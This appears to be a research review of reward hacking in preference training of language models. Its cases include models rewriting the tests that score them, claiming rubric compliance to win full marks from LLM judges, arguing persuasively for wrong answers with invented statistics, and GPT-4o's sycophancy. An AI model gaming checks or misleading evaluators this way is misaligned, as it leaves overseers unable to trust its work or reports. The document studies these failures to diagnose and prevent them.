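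ODIN (2024), which gives the reward model a separate output head for length so that training can ignore it, says offline methods may be less prone to reward hacking but aren't immune. Song and colleagues instead expect online methods to be less prone to it when the data covers too little. Both can be right, because ODIN's remark is about exploiting a learned reward and Song's point is about thin data. Singhal's length figures fit ODIN's remark, while Tang's results and the CodeContests collapse fit Song's point.

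### The regimes side by side

None of these studies classifies a policy's exploits by origin in both offline and online training. Singhal's study comes closest, but it tracks only one exploit. The table below combines results from separate experiments, including several from earlier sections. "Measured" means an experiment in that regime connected the exploit to its source, "inferred" means the evidence is indirect, and "untested" means none of these studies covers the case.

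| Regime | Likely dominant kind | Support |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, small KL budget | Inherited | Inferred: length explains more of the policy's change under tight budgets |
| DPO, large KL budget | Extrapolation error, while inherited exploits keep growing | Inferred: policies that fit the labels equally well differ in quality |
| Best-of-n | Inherited | Measured for planted formatting preferences up to n = 256; otherwise inferred |
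| Online with a reward model, tight penalty | Inherited | Measured for length, which dominated on two of three datasets |
| Online with a reward model, loose penalty | Inherited, perhaps joined by discovered exploits | Measured for length, on the same two datasets; otherwise inferred |
| Online with an LLM judge, no penalty | Discovered | Measured, mainly with seeded patterns |
| Long runs on current models | Unknown | Untested |

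Best-of-n belongs with inherited exploits because it can only choose among answers that the unchanged starting policy writes. If that policy produces a worthless pattern once in 10,000 answers, the pattern appears among 16 candidates for only about 0.16% of prompts. This fits Ivison's best-of-16 results, in which average scores rose by 5.8 to 10.3 points, depending on the reward model, and scores on a safety test barely changed. With 60,000 candidates, as in Gao's largest run, the pattern would almost always appear, and a reward model that overrated it could pick it every time.

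The loose-penalty row is the least certain of those with evidence. Length dominated the reward gain in Singhal's ordinary PPO runs, but a discovered exploit could add little to the average score and still spoil many answers. Baldo's 2026 counselling and fiction runs may have contained both kinds, and we can't tell from their benchmark scores which did more harm.

Baldo's experiments also come closest to a test on a current model, but the runs were short. Longer runs should favour discovered exploits because a rare pattern gets more chances to appear. The size of this effect depends on how often a strong current model writes such patterns to begin with, and neither Baldo's nor Lyu's experiments measured that at larger scale.

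The rule that exploits are inherited in offline training and discovered in online training is incomplete about offline training and more misleading about online training. It fits DPO with a small KL budget and online training against an LLM judge, but it omits the extrapolation errors of offline training, which can be severe, as in the CodeContests run. The safety losses after training on Chatbot Arena came from the labels under PPO as well as DPO, and in Singhal's experiments PPO acquired more of the length preference than DPO did. A developer who applied the rule to those PPO models would look for a new flaw in the reward model and leave the labels unchanged.

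The type of scorer seems to be a better guide to which kind of exploit dominates than whether the policy samples its own answers. A reward model fitted to preference data can carry that data's biases into online training, but an LLM judge that has never seen the labels can't. This is also an inference, because none of these experiments trained the same policy on the same task against both kinds of scorer.

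## What happens when online training follows offline training?

Developers often train a model offline first, on example answers or with DPO on labelled pairs, and then online, on its own samples scored by a reward model, a judge or a test program. Both stages can contribute to an exploit. The offline stage changes how often the policy writes a pattern, and the online stage reinforces the patterns it writes that the scorer accepts. Lyu and colleagues relied on this when they used fine-tuning to seed worthless answers before GRPO.

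Offline training can make a pattern rarer or more common before online training begins. Suppose a policy writes a worthless pattern in 1.2% of its answers, and the pattern loses 60% of its comparisons in the preference data. At β = 0.1, the optimal DPO policy divides the odds of the pattern by 58, which leaves it in about 0.02% of answers. An online run with 256 responses per update would then sample the pattern about once every 19 updates. Without offline training, it would sample the pattern about three times per update. If the pattern had instead won 60% of its comparisons, the optimal DPO policy would write it in about 41% of answers.

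The reference policy matters too. If the online stage penalises distance from the offline-trained policy instead of the original one, the two amplifications multiply. In the earlier example, where the longer response won 60% of comparisons, DPO at β = 0.1 gave odds of 58 to 1. Online training at the same β, against a reward model fitted to the same labels, would raise the odds to about 3,300 to 1, the same as a single stage at β = 0.05.

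### A few bad examples in the fine-tuning data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how a small share of cheating examples affects later training. The task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, so a model can earn it by rewriting the test. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples for an imitation stage, and the team kept the 15,599 that passed. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had cheated.

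Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat under GRPO. With it, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B started near zero and peaked at cheating on 80% to 90% of problems. The 1.2% of imitation examples that cheated were probably enough for GRPO to start reinforcing the behavior. Each update used 32 problems with 8 answers each, so a policy that cheated as often as its examples did would earn about three wrong rewards per update. That is above 1.92, the lowest exposure at which Lyu's main runs showed exploitation. But Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat after the same imitation stage, so the examples weren't enough for every model.

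Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage kept Qwen2.5-7B's cheating near zero throughout the same GRPO run. The model also solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy the team tried. So cleaning the data prevented an exploit that would have become common only during online training.

The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. In a second test, the team used fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at every share, even though 5% is only 100 examples. It had cheated less than 20% of the time with roughly 190 cheats among the original 15,599 examples, though the two tests also differ in how much good data the model saw. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that learned to cheat without any imitation stage, did so on about 60% of problems. After fine-tuning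 on the set with 5% cheats, its rate levelled off at about 19%. The 95% of honest examples may have suppressed the cheating, though the team didn't measure the two rates in the same way.

Here, the model could edit the program that scored it, and a successful edit earned full reward every time. A learned reward model usually overrates exploits less consistently, so the same 1.2% might have less effect there.

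Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found a similar dependence on the earlier stage when an LLM judge did the scoring. They prepared Qwen2.5 models for GRPO in two ways. One group imitated complete answers written by a larger teacher model, which had seen the scoring rubric and was told to maximise its score. The other group used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers itself and, at each token, moves its probabilities towards those of a teacher that can see the rubric.

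After 600 GRPO updates on science questions, a keyword search flagged claims of correctness or rubric compliance in 75.2% of answers from the policy that started from imitation and 1.7% of answers from the policy that started from distillation. On a prompt asking for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, the imitation-started policy's answer included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. The distilled policy's answer contained real formulas and scored 0.648. When the team regraded the flagged answers and told the judge not to credit such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 for the imitation-started policy and from 0.894 to 0.889 for the distilled one.

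Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers contained such claims, which the student copied and GRPO then reinforced. But they didn't count the claims in the teacher's answers, and the teacher's instructions told it not to mention the rubric. In another run, they dropped the instruction to maximise the score, and the policy learned a different exploit, writing outlines that told the reader what to explain without explaining it. By update 896, regrading cut that run's average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The wording of the teacher's instructions may therefore affect which exploit appears more than whether one appears.

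### Does cautious offline training make later hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious offline stage, with a large β that keeps the policy near its reference, is the riskier choice before online training. One would expect it to be safer if later exploits build on what the policy learned offline. The team trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, then trained each resulting policy online on GSM8K problems. They used the average score from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models fitted to UltraFeedback as the reward, and measured true performance by the share of exactly correct answers.

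The gap at any point in the run is the proxy reward divided by its starting value, minus the accuracy divided by its starting value. If the proxy reward rises by half while accuracy stays the same, the gap is 0.5. Cumulative damage is the area under the gap over the run, counting only the stretches where the gap is positive.

| β in offline training | Cumulative damage | Disagreement among the reward models |
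|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Damage rises with β, and the paper reports a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05. But three results can fall in only six orders, so this one would occur by chance a sixth of the time, giving a one-sided p-value of 0.17, far from significant. The paper reports no repeated runs, although its reproduction protocol specifies at least three random seeds. Its fitted curve puts the best β at about 1.08, but the curve has three parameters and three data points, so it would fit closely whether or not the relationship was real, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge.

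The direction of the gap is a more serious problem. Sahoo and colleagues describe the gap as negative throughout and conclude that the proxy reward overestimates true performance. But by their own definition, a negative gap means that accuracy grew more, relative to its starting value, than the proxy reward did, which is the reverse of reward hacking. The damage totals count only the stretches where the gap was positive.

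In the run with the smallest β, the gap fell to about −3 million. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a ratio that large requires a starting accuracy of almost zero. The formula adds a tiny constant, about 0.00000012, to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If the first evaluation found no correct answers, a later accuracy of about 36% would produce a gap of −3 million. This explanation is an inference. If it is correct, it would undermine the comparison, because damage in that run could accumulate only while measured accuracy was exactly zero, and the low total of 31.1 might reflect one unlucky evaluation at the start.

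The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a large β lowers the policy's entropy, which pushes its answers away from the reward models' training data, where the reward models disagree and the policy can exploit them. But the three policies began online training with nearly the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and their answers moved closer to the training data as β rose. The paper also states a formal proposition that entropy falls as β grows, but derives the opposite in its appendix proof. Disagreement among the reward models does rise with β, but this trend, too, comes from only three policies.

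The online stage also has a confound, because its penalty for moving away from the DPO policy was proportional to the β used offline. The most conservative policy therefore had the strictest online penalty too, so even a real difference in damage could come from either stage.

A convincing test would fix the online penalty and vary only the offline β, over at least five values with several runs each. Five values would fall in the predicted order by chance only one time in 120. The test would report raw accuracy on a large test set and compare runs at the same KL divergence. The results would support the claim if accuracy fell while the proxy reward rose, and fell further for policies with larger β. The claim would fail if the drop in accuracy showed no trend with β under a fixed online penalty, or if it depended on the online penalty instead.

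The arithmetic at the start of this section suggests that the effect of a cautious offline stage depends on the labels. Such a stage leaves patterns near their original frequency, which helps when the labels favour a bad pattern and hurts when they would have suppressed it. An experiment could test this by seeding one bad pattern of each type before DPO.

### Loops that alternate sampling, judging and DPO

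Some developers combine the stages in a loop, as in iterative DPO, where each round trains on scored answers from the latest policy. A round can be as short as a single training iteration. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which the current model writes two answers during each iteration and a language model chooses between them.

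A loop of judging and DPO makes it harder to classify an exploit as inherited or discovered. Each round's pairs are preference data for the DPO step that follows, so if the judge wrongly rewards a habit in one round, the labels favour it in the next. The exploit counts as inherited if the labels from before the loop already favoured it.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model as policy and judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of grading. The grades came from a version trained only on the human-written answers, and the team kept those that agreed with human rankings. The model trained on both sets then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five, and the team used DPO to train it on the best and worst answers. Over two rounds of DPO, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged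 by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. The method didn't improve mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that it mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

In theory, such a loop can strengthen the policy's existing habits. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) models the self-reward as the log-probability the current policy assigns to an answer. If each round fits that reward exactly at β = 1, it squares the odds between any two answers. An answer that starts out twice as likely as another becomes 4 times as likely after one round, 16 after two and 256 after three. This is an extreme case, because real judges read the answer and apply written criteria. But it shows that a loop can amplify a habit that no label favoured and that the policy never had to discover.

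Using a fixed judge removes part of this feedback. In *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the model from before preference training to judge pairs written by the changing policy. On TL;DR summaries, their method scored 2.97 on a separate model's quality rating, while training against a reward model scored 2.78. The reward-model run also lost overlap with the human-written summaries. Its ROUGE score fell to 0.210 from the starting model's 0.271, while the self-judging run scored 0.275. That fits their claim of less reward hacking, but ROUGE only counts shared words and phrases, and the main experiments used a policy of 1.1 billion parameters.

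Several loops stop improving after a few rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran one loop with rewards from a DPO-trained policy and another with an LLM judge. In both, the length-adjusted win rate fell in the third round. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round was a cause, but it didn't test this. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a more abrupt failure when a model trains on a reward computed without correct answers. Accuracy on held-out problems suddenly dropped and the KL penalty jumped. Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented the failure over three passes, probably because the average reward was already near 0.9 and left little to learn. Similarly, Lyu's policies exploited their judges only on hard problems.

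### Which kind is the growth in length?

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the best record of answers lengthening over repeated rounds of training, in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from a 7-billion-parameter chat model whose AlpacaEval answers averaged 1,376 characters. The first round of DPO used the two top-ranked answers to each prompt in Nectar, a dataset whose answers GPT-4 had ranked. In the next two rounds, the policy wrote the pairs and Starling-RM-34B, a reward model trained on Nectar, labelled them. The average answer grew to about 2,060 characters after the first round and about 5,600 after the third, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's.

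| Policy | Raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Length-adjusted win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, length penalty from the second | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

From the first round to the third, win rates on AlpacaEval rose, but scores on the other two benchmarks fell. Liu and colleagues found meaningless repetition and overcomplicated reasoning in the longest answers. One of their examples, an explanation of why the moon is visible by day, uses a numbered list with bold headings and says that a full moon is easy to see in daytime, although it is above the horizon mostly at night.

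The growth probably began as an inherited exploit. GPT-4's rankings supplied the first round's preference pairs and trained the reward model used in later rounds, so any preference for length in those rankings entered training twice. Each round also used the previous policy as its reference, so the amplification compounded. If the reward stayed the same, three rounds at one value of β would have the same optimum as a single run at a third of that β.

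The pace of growth fits this account. Answers became about 1.5 times as long in the first round and, on average, about 1.65 times as long in each of the next two. A rare pattern that the policy had to discover would more likely stay invisible for a while and then surge, as in Lyu's runs. But three rounds are too few to establish a curve, and Liu and colleagues tuned β separately for each round.

The inherited preference for length may not fully explain the policy's behaviour by the third round, because Nectar's GPT-4 rankings are unlikely to have favoured meaningless repetition. If the reward model gave repetitive answers high scores because they were long, it was extending a learned preference to lengths that its training data barely covered. Park's team blamed the same kind of extrapolation for length growth under plain DPO. If the reward model instead had a separate weakness for repetition,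 the policy had discovered a new exploit. The reported lengths and win rates are consistent with both explanations. Fresh human comparisons in each round, as in Wolf's design, would probably catch the repetition but might reinforce the preference for length.

Training on the first round's pairs for more than one pass brought no significant gain. The later gains in win rate therefore depended on fresh answers, and much of the growth in length probably did too. This doesn't make the exploit a discovered one, because every policy already writes answers of varying length, and a scorer that rates longer ones even slightly higher can raise the average length in every round.

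A reward model's preference for length can also persist after a change of training method. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how a team built a company's in-house assistant from Qwen3-8B. DPO lengthened its average answer on a Russian version of Arena-Hard from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. When the team used GRPO without length and KL penalties, the policy exploited the reward model's preference for long answers. The team then scaled the reward according to how each answer's length compared with that of a much larger Qwen model's answer to the same prompt, and raised the KL penalty. With both changes, answers averaged 1,220 tokens, shorter than before any preference training.

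The length penalty in Liu's loop kept answers near 2,000 characters and improved most of the scores, but accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third, below the starting model's 72.0%. Either the reward model rewarded something else that hurt mathematics, or repeated training on chat prompts reduced the model's mathematical ability.

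## How can one tell which kind an observed exploit is?

A developer who notices a suspected exploit in a trained model needs to know where it came from, because relabelling the preference data won't fix a flaw that exists only in the reward model. The comparisons of offline and online runs showed that the training method is a poor guide to the source. The table lists seven tests and the results that would suggest each kind of exploit. None of the studies discussed so far ran all seven on one model, and each test can mislead when used alone.

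| Test | Points to an inherited exploit | Points to a discovered exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regress the labels on the feature | The feature raises a response's chance of winning | It has no effect, lowers the chance, or never appears in the data |
| 2. Count the feature in preferred, rejected and starting-policy responses | More common in preferred than in rejected responses | No more common in preferred responses, and rare in the starting policy's |
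| 3. Score pairs that differ only in the feature | The scorer favours it, and so do the labels | The scorer favours it, but the labels don't |
| 4. Rescore the outputs with other reward models trained on the same data | All of them overrate the outputs | Only some of them do |
| 5. Train DPO on the same pairs | The behaviour appears | It doesn't |
| 6. Have people label the trained policy's outputs | They choose the behaviour too | They reject it |
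| 7. Track the behaviour during training | It grows from the first updates | It stays near zero, then surges |

### Regressions and counts

A logistic regression predicts the winner of each pair from the feature and anything else that might matter. The feature's coefficient has the same units as the reward, so dividing it by β gives the expected shift in the feature's log-odds under the optimal policy. A coefficient of 0.2 at β = 0.1 gives a shift of 2, which multiplies the odds of the feature by about 7.4. A feature that appears in 5% of the starting policy's answers would then appear in about 28%. If it appears in 90% of the trained policy's answers, the labels probably don't explain the whole increase.

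A small dataset can hide a bias that matters. With 500 pairs in which only one response has the feature, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.2 percentage points, so a true rate of 52% is hard to distinguish from chance. Yet at β = 0.05 the optimal policy raises 52% to 83%. The regression can also attribute the preference to the wrong feature if it leaves out whatever the annotators were responding to, as probably happened with jargon.

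Counting is simpler and also covers the starting policy, so it shows whether training amplified an existing pattern or created a new one. If a pattern is missing from 4,000 samples, its true rate could still be as high as 0.075%, which would produce about 58 cases in a run of 76,800 responses. Lyu and colleagues found 4,000 samples enough for their runs of 300 updates. The lowest exposure that led to exploitation in those runs was 1.92 wrong rewards per update. Even with a judge that always accepted it, a pattern would have to appear about 30 times in 4,000 samples to reach that level. Rarer patterns could matter in a longer run.

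### Editing one feature at a time

Scoring pairs of responses that differ in a single feature shows whether the scorer responds to that feature or to something that usually accompanies it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why the obvious ways of testing this fail. Comparing the average scores of responses with and without the feature also captures every other difference between the two groups. Having a language model rewrite a response to change the feature is better, but the rewriter also changes other things, such as spelling.

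Their test case used film reviews and a feature that shouldn't affect the score, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. The reward model gave one such review a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The team then had GPT-4o revise the rewrite to start with a vowel again. The score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

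The double rewrite removes the bias if the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. Both assumptions are doubtful for length, since making an answer longer usually adds material and making it shorter removes some. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes ideal edits of this kind as intractable and approximates them with a language model's rewrites.

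Reber and colleagues point out that adding a feature to responses that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it, so it also matters which responses the developer edits. For an exploit, removing the behaviour from the trained policy's own answers is usually the more relevant edit, because the scorer may treat those answers differently from the ones it was trained on.

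A positive result shows only that the scorer rewards the feature. Checking whether it learned this from the labels requires the regression and the counts.

### Other reward models

If the labels taught a reward model to overrate something, other reward models trained on the same labels should overrate it too. The developer can train several with different random seeds and base models, then have them score the suspicious outputs. Only the differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful, so the developer should compare how each model ranks the answers to one prompt.

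Comparing reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed is too lenient a test. When Eisenstein and colleagues had one reward model pick the best of several answers, models that shared its pretraining also overrated the picks, while models with a different pretraining seed scored them significantly lower. The gap didn't disappear as the reward models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. When the researchers trained policies online, the reward models' rankings of the policies' answers diverged further, especially under a weak KL penalty.

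Agreement between reward models doesn't prove that the labels caused the error either, because it may come from pretraining. A reward model begins as a language model that has already learned which words and ideas go together. The preference data changes its scores mainly where winners and losers differ, and elsewhere much of the score still depends on what the base model learned in pretraining. Five reward models built on the same base can therefore share an error that no label supports.

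Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found such differences in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They asked ten leading open reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma, which ranked words about relationships higher. An earlier comparison used two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its top score to "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love".

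The same split appears in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models assign to these words before any reward training. When the team trained its own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings, the difference reappeared, and it persisted as they varied the source and amount of data. The experiment shows that reward models trained on identical labels can still reward different answers. It doesn't show how often pretraining causes an exploit, because one-word answers to questions about values are far from ordinary use.

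Under the definitions used here, an error from pretraining that a policy finds and exploits is a discovered exploit, even if every reward model built on that base model shares it. To distinguish it from an inherited exploit, a developer can change the base model while keeping the labels, and then change the labels while keeping the original base, for example by removing the pairs in which the feature varies. If the error disappears only with a new base, pretraining is the more likely cause. If it remains after each change, the cause may be another feature in the labels or something the two bases share, since their pretraining data probably overlap.

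### DPO on the same pairs

If DPO produces the same behaviour as the online run, the labels were probably sufficient to cause it. The comparison is fair only if both policies have a similar KL divergence from the reference model, and running several values of β and several seeds is safer than relying on one run.

DPO can also produce behaviour that goes against its labels, as when Code Llama stopped solving programming problems after training on correct solutions. A useful control is to balance the labels so that the feature no longer predicts the winner, then train again. Behaviour that persists probably comes from drift beyond the data or from another feature that balancing missed. An exploit's absence under DPO is weaker evidence than its presence, because DPO's implicit reward may fit the labels less well than a separate reward model does, as in Singhal's experiments.

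Some online runs have no preference data to test. The developer could sample pairs of answers from the starting policy, have the judge pick the better answer in each pair, and train DPO on those choices, but an exploit that the starting policy almost never writes won't be in the pairs.

### Asking people about the new answers

Having people label the trained policy's answers shows whether the reward model's scores still match people's judgements. Labellers similar to the original annotators can show whether the behaviour extends a preference already in the labels, while experts with enough time can show whether it is an exploit at all. If both groups reject an answer that the reward model scored highly, the reward model has probably made an error of its own.

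People may approve of a behaviour because it is a real improvement or because they missed the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the second possibility on tasks with known answers. In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and experienced Python programmers had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

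The question-answering models trained with PPO against one of two reward models, one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and the other to human judgements of similar arguments. The programming reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose it because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. In all three cases, PPO barely increased the share of correct answers, but people approved more of the answers. The false-positive rate in the table is how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer on questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO.

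| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after PPO | False-positive rate, before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

On programming, evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's answers (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't getting lazier. The trained question-answering model had become better at arguing for wrong answers. It invented plausible statistics and kept its argument consistent, while the starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators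 relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

When the team trained against the true measure of correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem. All the models had about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were hard enough that evaluators had high error rates even before PPO.

The programming result complicates diagnosis the most. No preference labels were involved, so the policy can't have inherited the exploit from them. It learned to write programs that pass easy tests without being correct, and people accepted many of these programs because their own checks also relied on easy tests. A developer who took this approval as a sign of an inherited exploit, or of a real improvement, would be wrong. Wen and colleagues also tried a classifier that reads a model's internal activations.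 It detects deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their PPO-trained models.

The safest version of the test therefore includes tasks with known answers, gives evaluators more time, and counts how often they accept wrong answers before and after training. Evaluators should also read many answers together, because a repeated opening like Baldo's "Okay" looks harmless in a single reply.

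### Early or late growth

The last test needs only a log of how often the behaviour appears in each batch. Steady growth from the start suggests that the starting policy already had the behaviour and the reward model could reward it immediately. A long flat stretch followed by a surge suggests that the behaviour was rare and the policy had to find it.

The curve shows how common the behaviour was at the start, not whether the labels favoured it. Lyu's policies exploited a lone "{" after only 40 updates when fine-tuning had made it common, but took 150 updates to exploit a judge built to accept any answer outside the required answer box. An inherited preference can appear late if the starting policy rarely acts on it, as with a model that used bold text in only 0.4% of answers. The timing is more informative when the developer compares it with the starting frequency.

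A plot of the raw share can also hide the early stages. In the simple model used earlier, a rare response's share p grows at a rate proportional to p², so 1/p falls by a constant amount per update. A plot of 1/p would fall steadily from 10,000 to 1,000 while a plot of p looks flat. The developer has to pool many batches to get a usable estimate of shares that small.

### Case one: longer answers

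Most of the tests suggest that the length exploit is inherited from the preference data. The labels slightly favoured longer answers, every member of Eisenstein's ensembles could overrate a wordy answer, and DPO lengthened answers from early in training.

Reber and colleagues measured several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length with the double rewrite, which compares edited pairs of answers, than with simple averages. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of simpler measurements. This seems to conflict with Singhal's finding that longer answers accounted for nearly all of PPO's reward gain on WebGPT. But Singhal compared answers that the policy had written, and the longer ones may also have been more detailed. A reward model that responds to detail would then appear to reward length, and the policy would still write longer answers.

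The evidence suggests that the exploit was inherited, though its final size depends partly on extrapolation. It is less certain that the annotators wanted length itself, and the double rewrite can't resolve this because its assumptions are doubtful for length.

### Case two: a judge that accepts "Thought process:"

The runs against LLM judges had no preference pairs, only problems with reference answers, so one can't run the regression, count the exploit in preferred and rejected responses, or run DPO on the original pairs. One can still count the exploit in the starting policy's responses, and Lyu's policy almost never wrote such answers before fine-tuning.

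The edited pair here has only the opener in place of an answer, so the judge should always reject it. Qwen2.5-7B accepted it on 86% of problems, far more often than it accepted the policy's ordinary answers to hard problems.

Testing the opener on other judges helps locate the flaw. The judge Huang's team fine-tuned accepted it more often than the off-the-shelf model it came from, so the fine-tuning probably made this weakness worse. The newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted it on only 3.2% of problems, and xVerify on almost none. The error is therefore specific to certain judges, and replacing the judge might remove it.

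Human labels are reliable here, since anyone can see that an opener with nothing after it isn't an answer. The timing also fits, since policies without planted patterns exploited no judge within 300 updates. All of this points to a discovered exploit. But if the examples used to fine-tune the policy had contained empty openers, the policy would have learned the habit from them, and only the judge's reward for it would be new. Lyu's team created that situation deliberately, and a developer could check for it by searching the fine-tuning data.

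### Case three: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

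OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. GPT-4o's online training combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and said ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

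Reweighting can cause such a change without altering any scorer. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.2 points off a flattering answer and the user ratings add 0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.06 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the reward by 0.08, and training starts to reinforce it.

Outsiders can run few of the seven tests because OpenAI published no figures on the ratings, the reward weights or the model's behaviour during training. The closest thing to a regression is OpenAI's statement that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee's audit found a similar preference among Chatbot Arena voters. Both suggest an inherited exploit, though OpenAI's labels were ratings of single answers rather than comparisons.

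Before releasing the new model, OpenAI tried it with a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive user results. Those results came from the same kind of feedback that had entered the reward, so they were unlikely to expose a bias in it. Wen's evaluators failed for a related reason. They checked programs in much the same way as the training reward did.

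The best explanation is that GPT-4o inherited its sycophancy from its users' preferences, and that the new mix of rewards let it grow. OpenAI could test this by repeating the training run twice, once without the user ratings and once with the old reward weights. If sycophancy still grew in both runs, something else would be the cause.

### Goblins in OpenAI's later models

OpenAI published much more of its diagnosis in another case. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit. ChatGPT's selectable "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which is about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere.

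OpenAI then compared answers from online training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same problems that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The answers weren't copies that differed only in the creature words, so the creature answers may also have been more playful in other ways. Removing those words from each answer and scoring it again would show whether the words themselves raised the score.

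In the training logs, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although only answers with the prompt received the Nerdy reward. A developer who checked only the rewards for ordinary conversations would have missed the source. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human labels or a model's judgements, so outsiders can't tell whether the first goblin mentions were inherited from preference data or discovered against a live reward model.

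The habit later spread through training data. OpenAI found many goblin and gremlin examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and it notes that fine-tuning on a model's own answers can reinforce a tic. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward signal and also filtered creature words from its training data, since removing the reward alone would have left examples for the next model to imitate.
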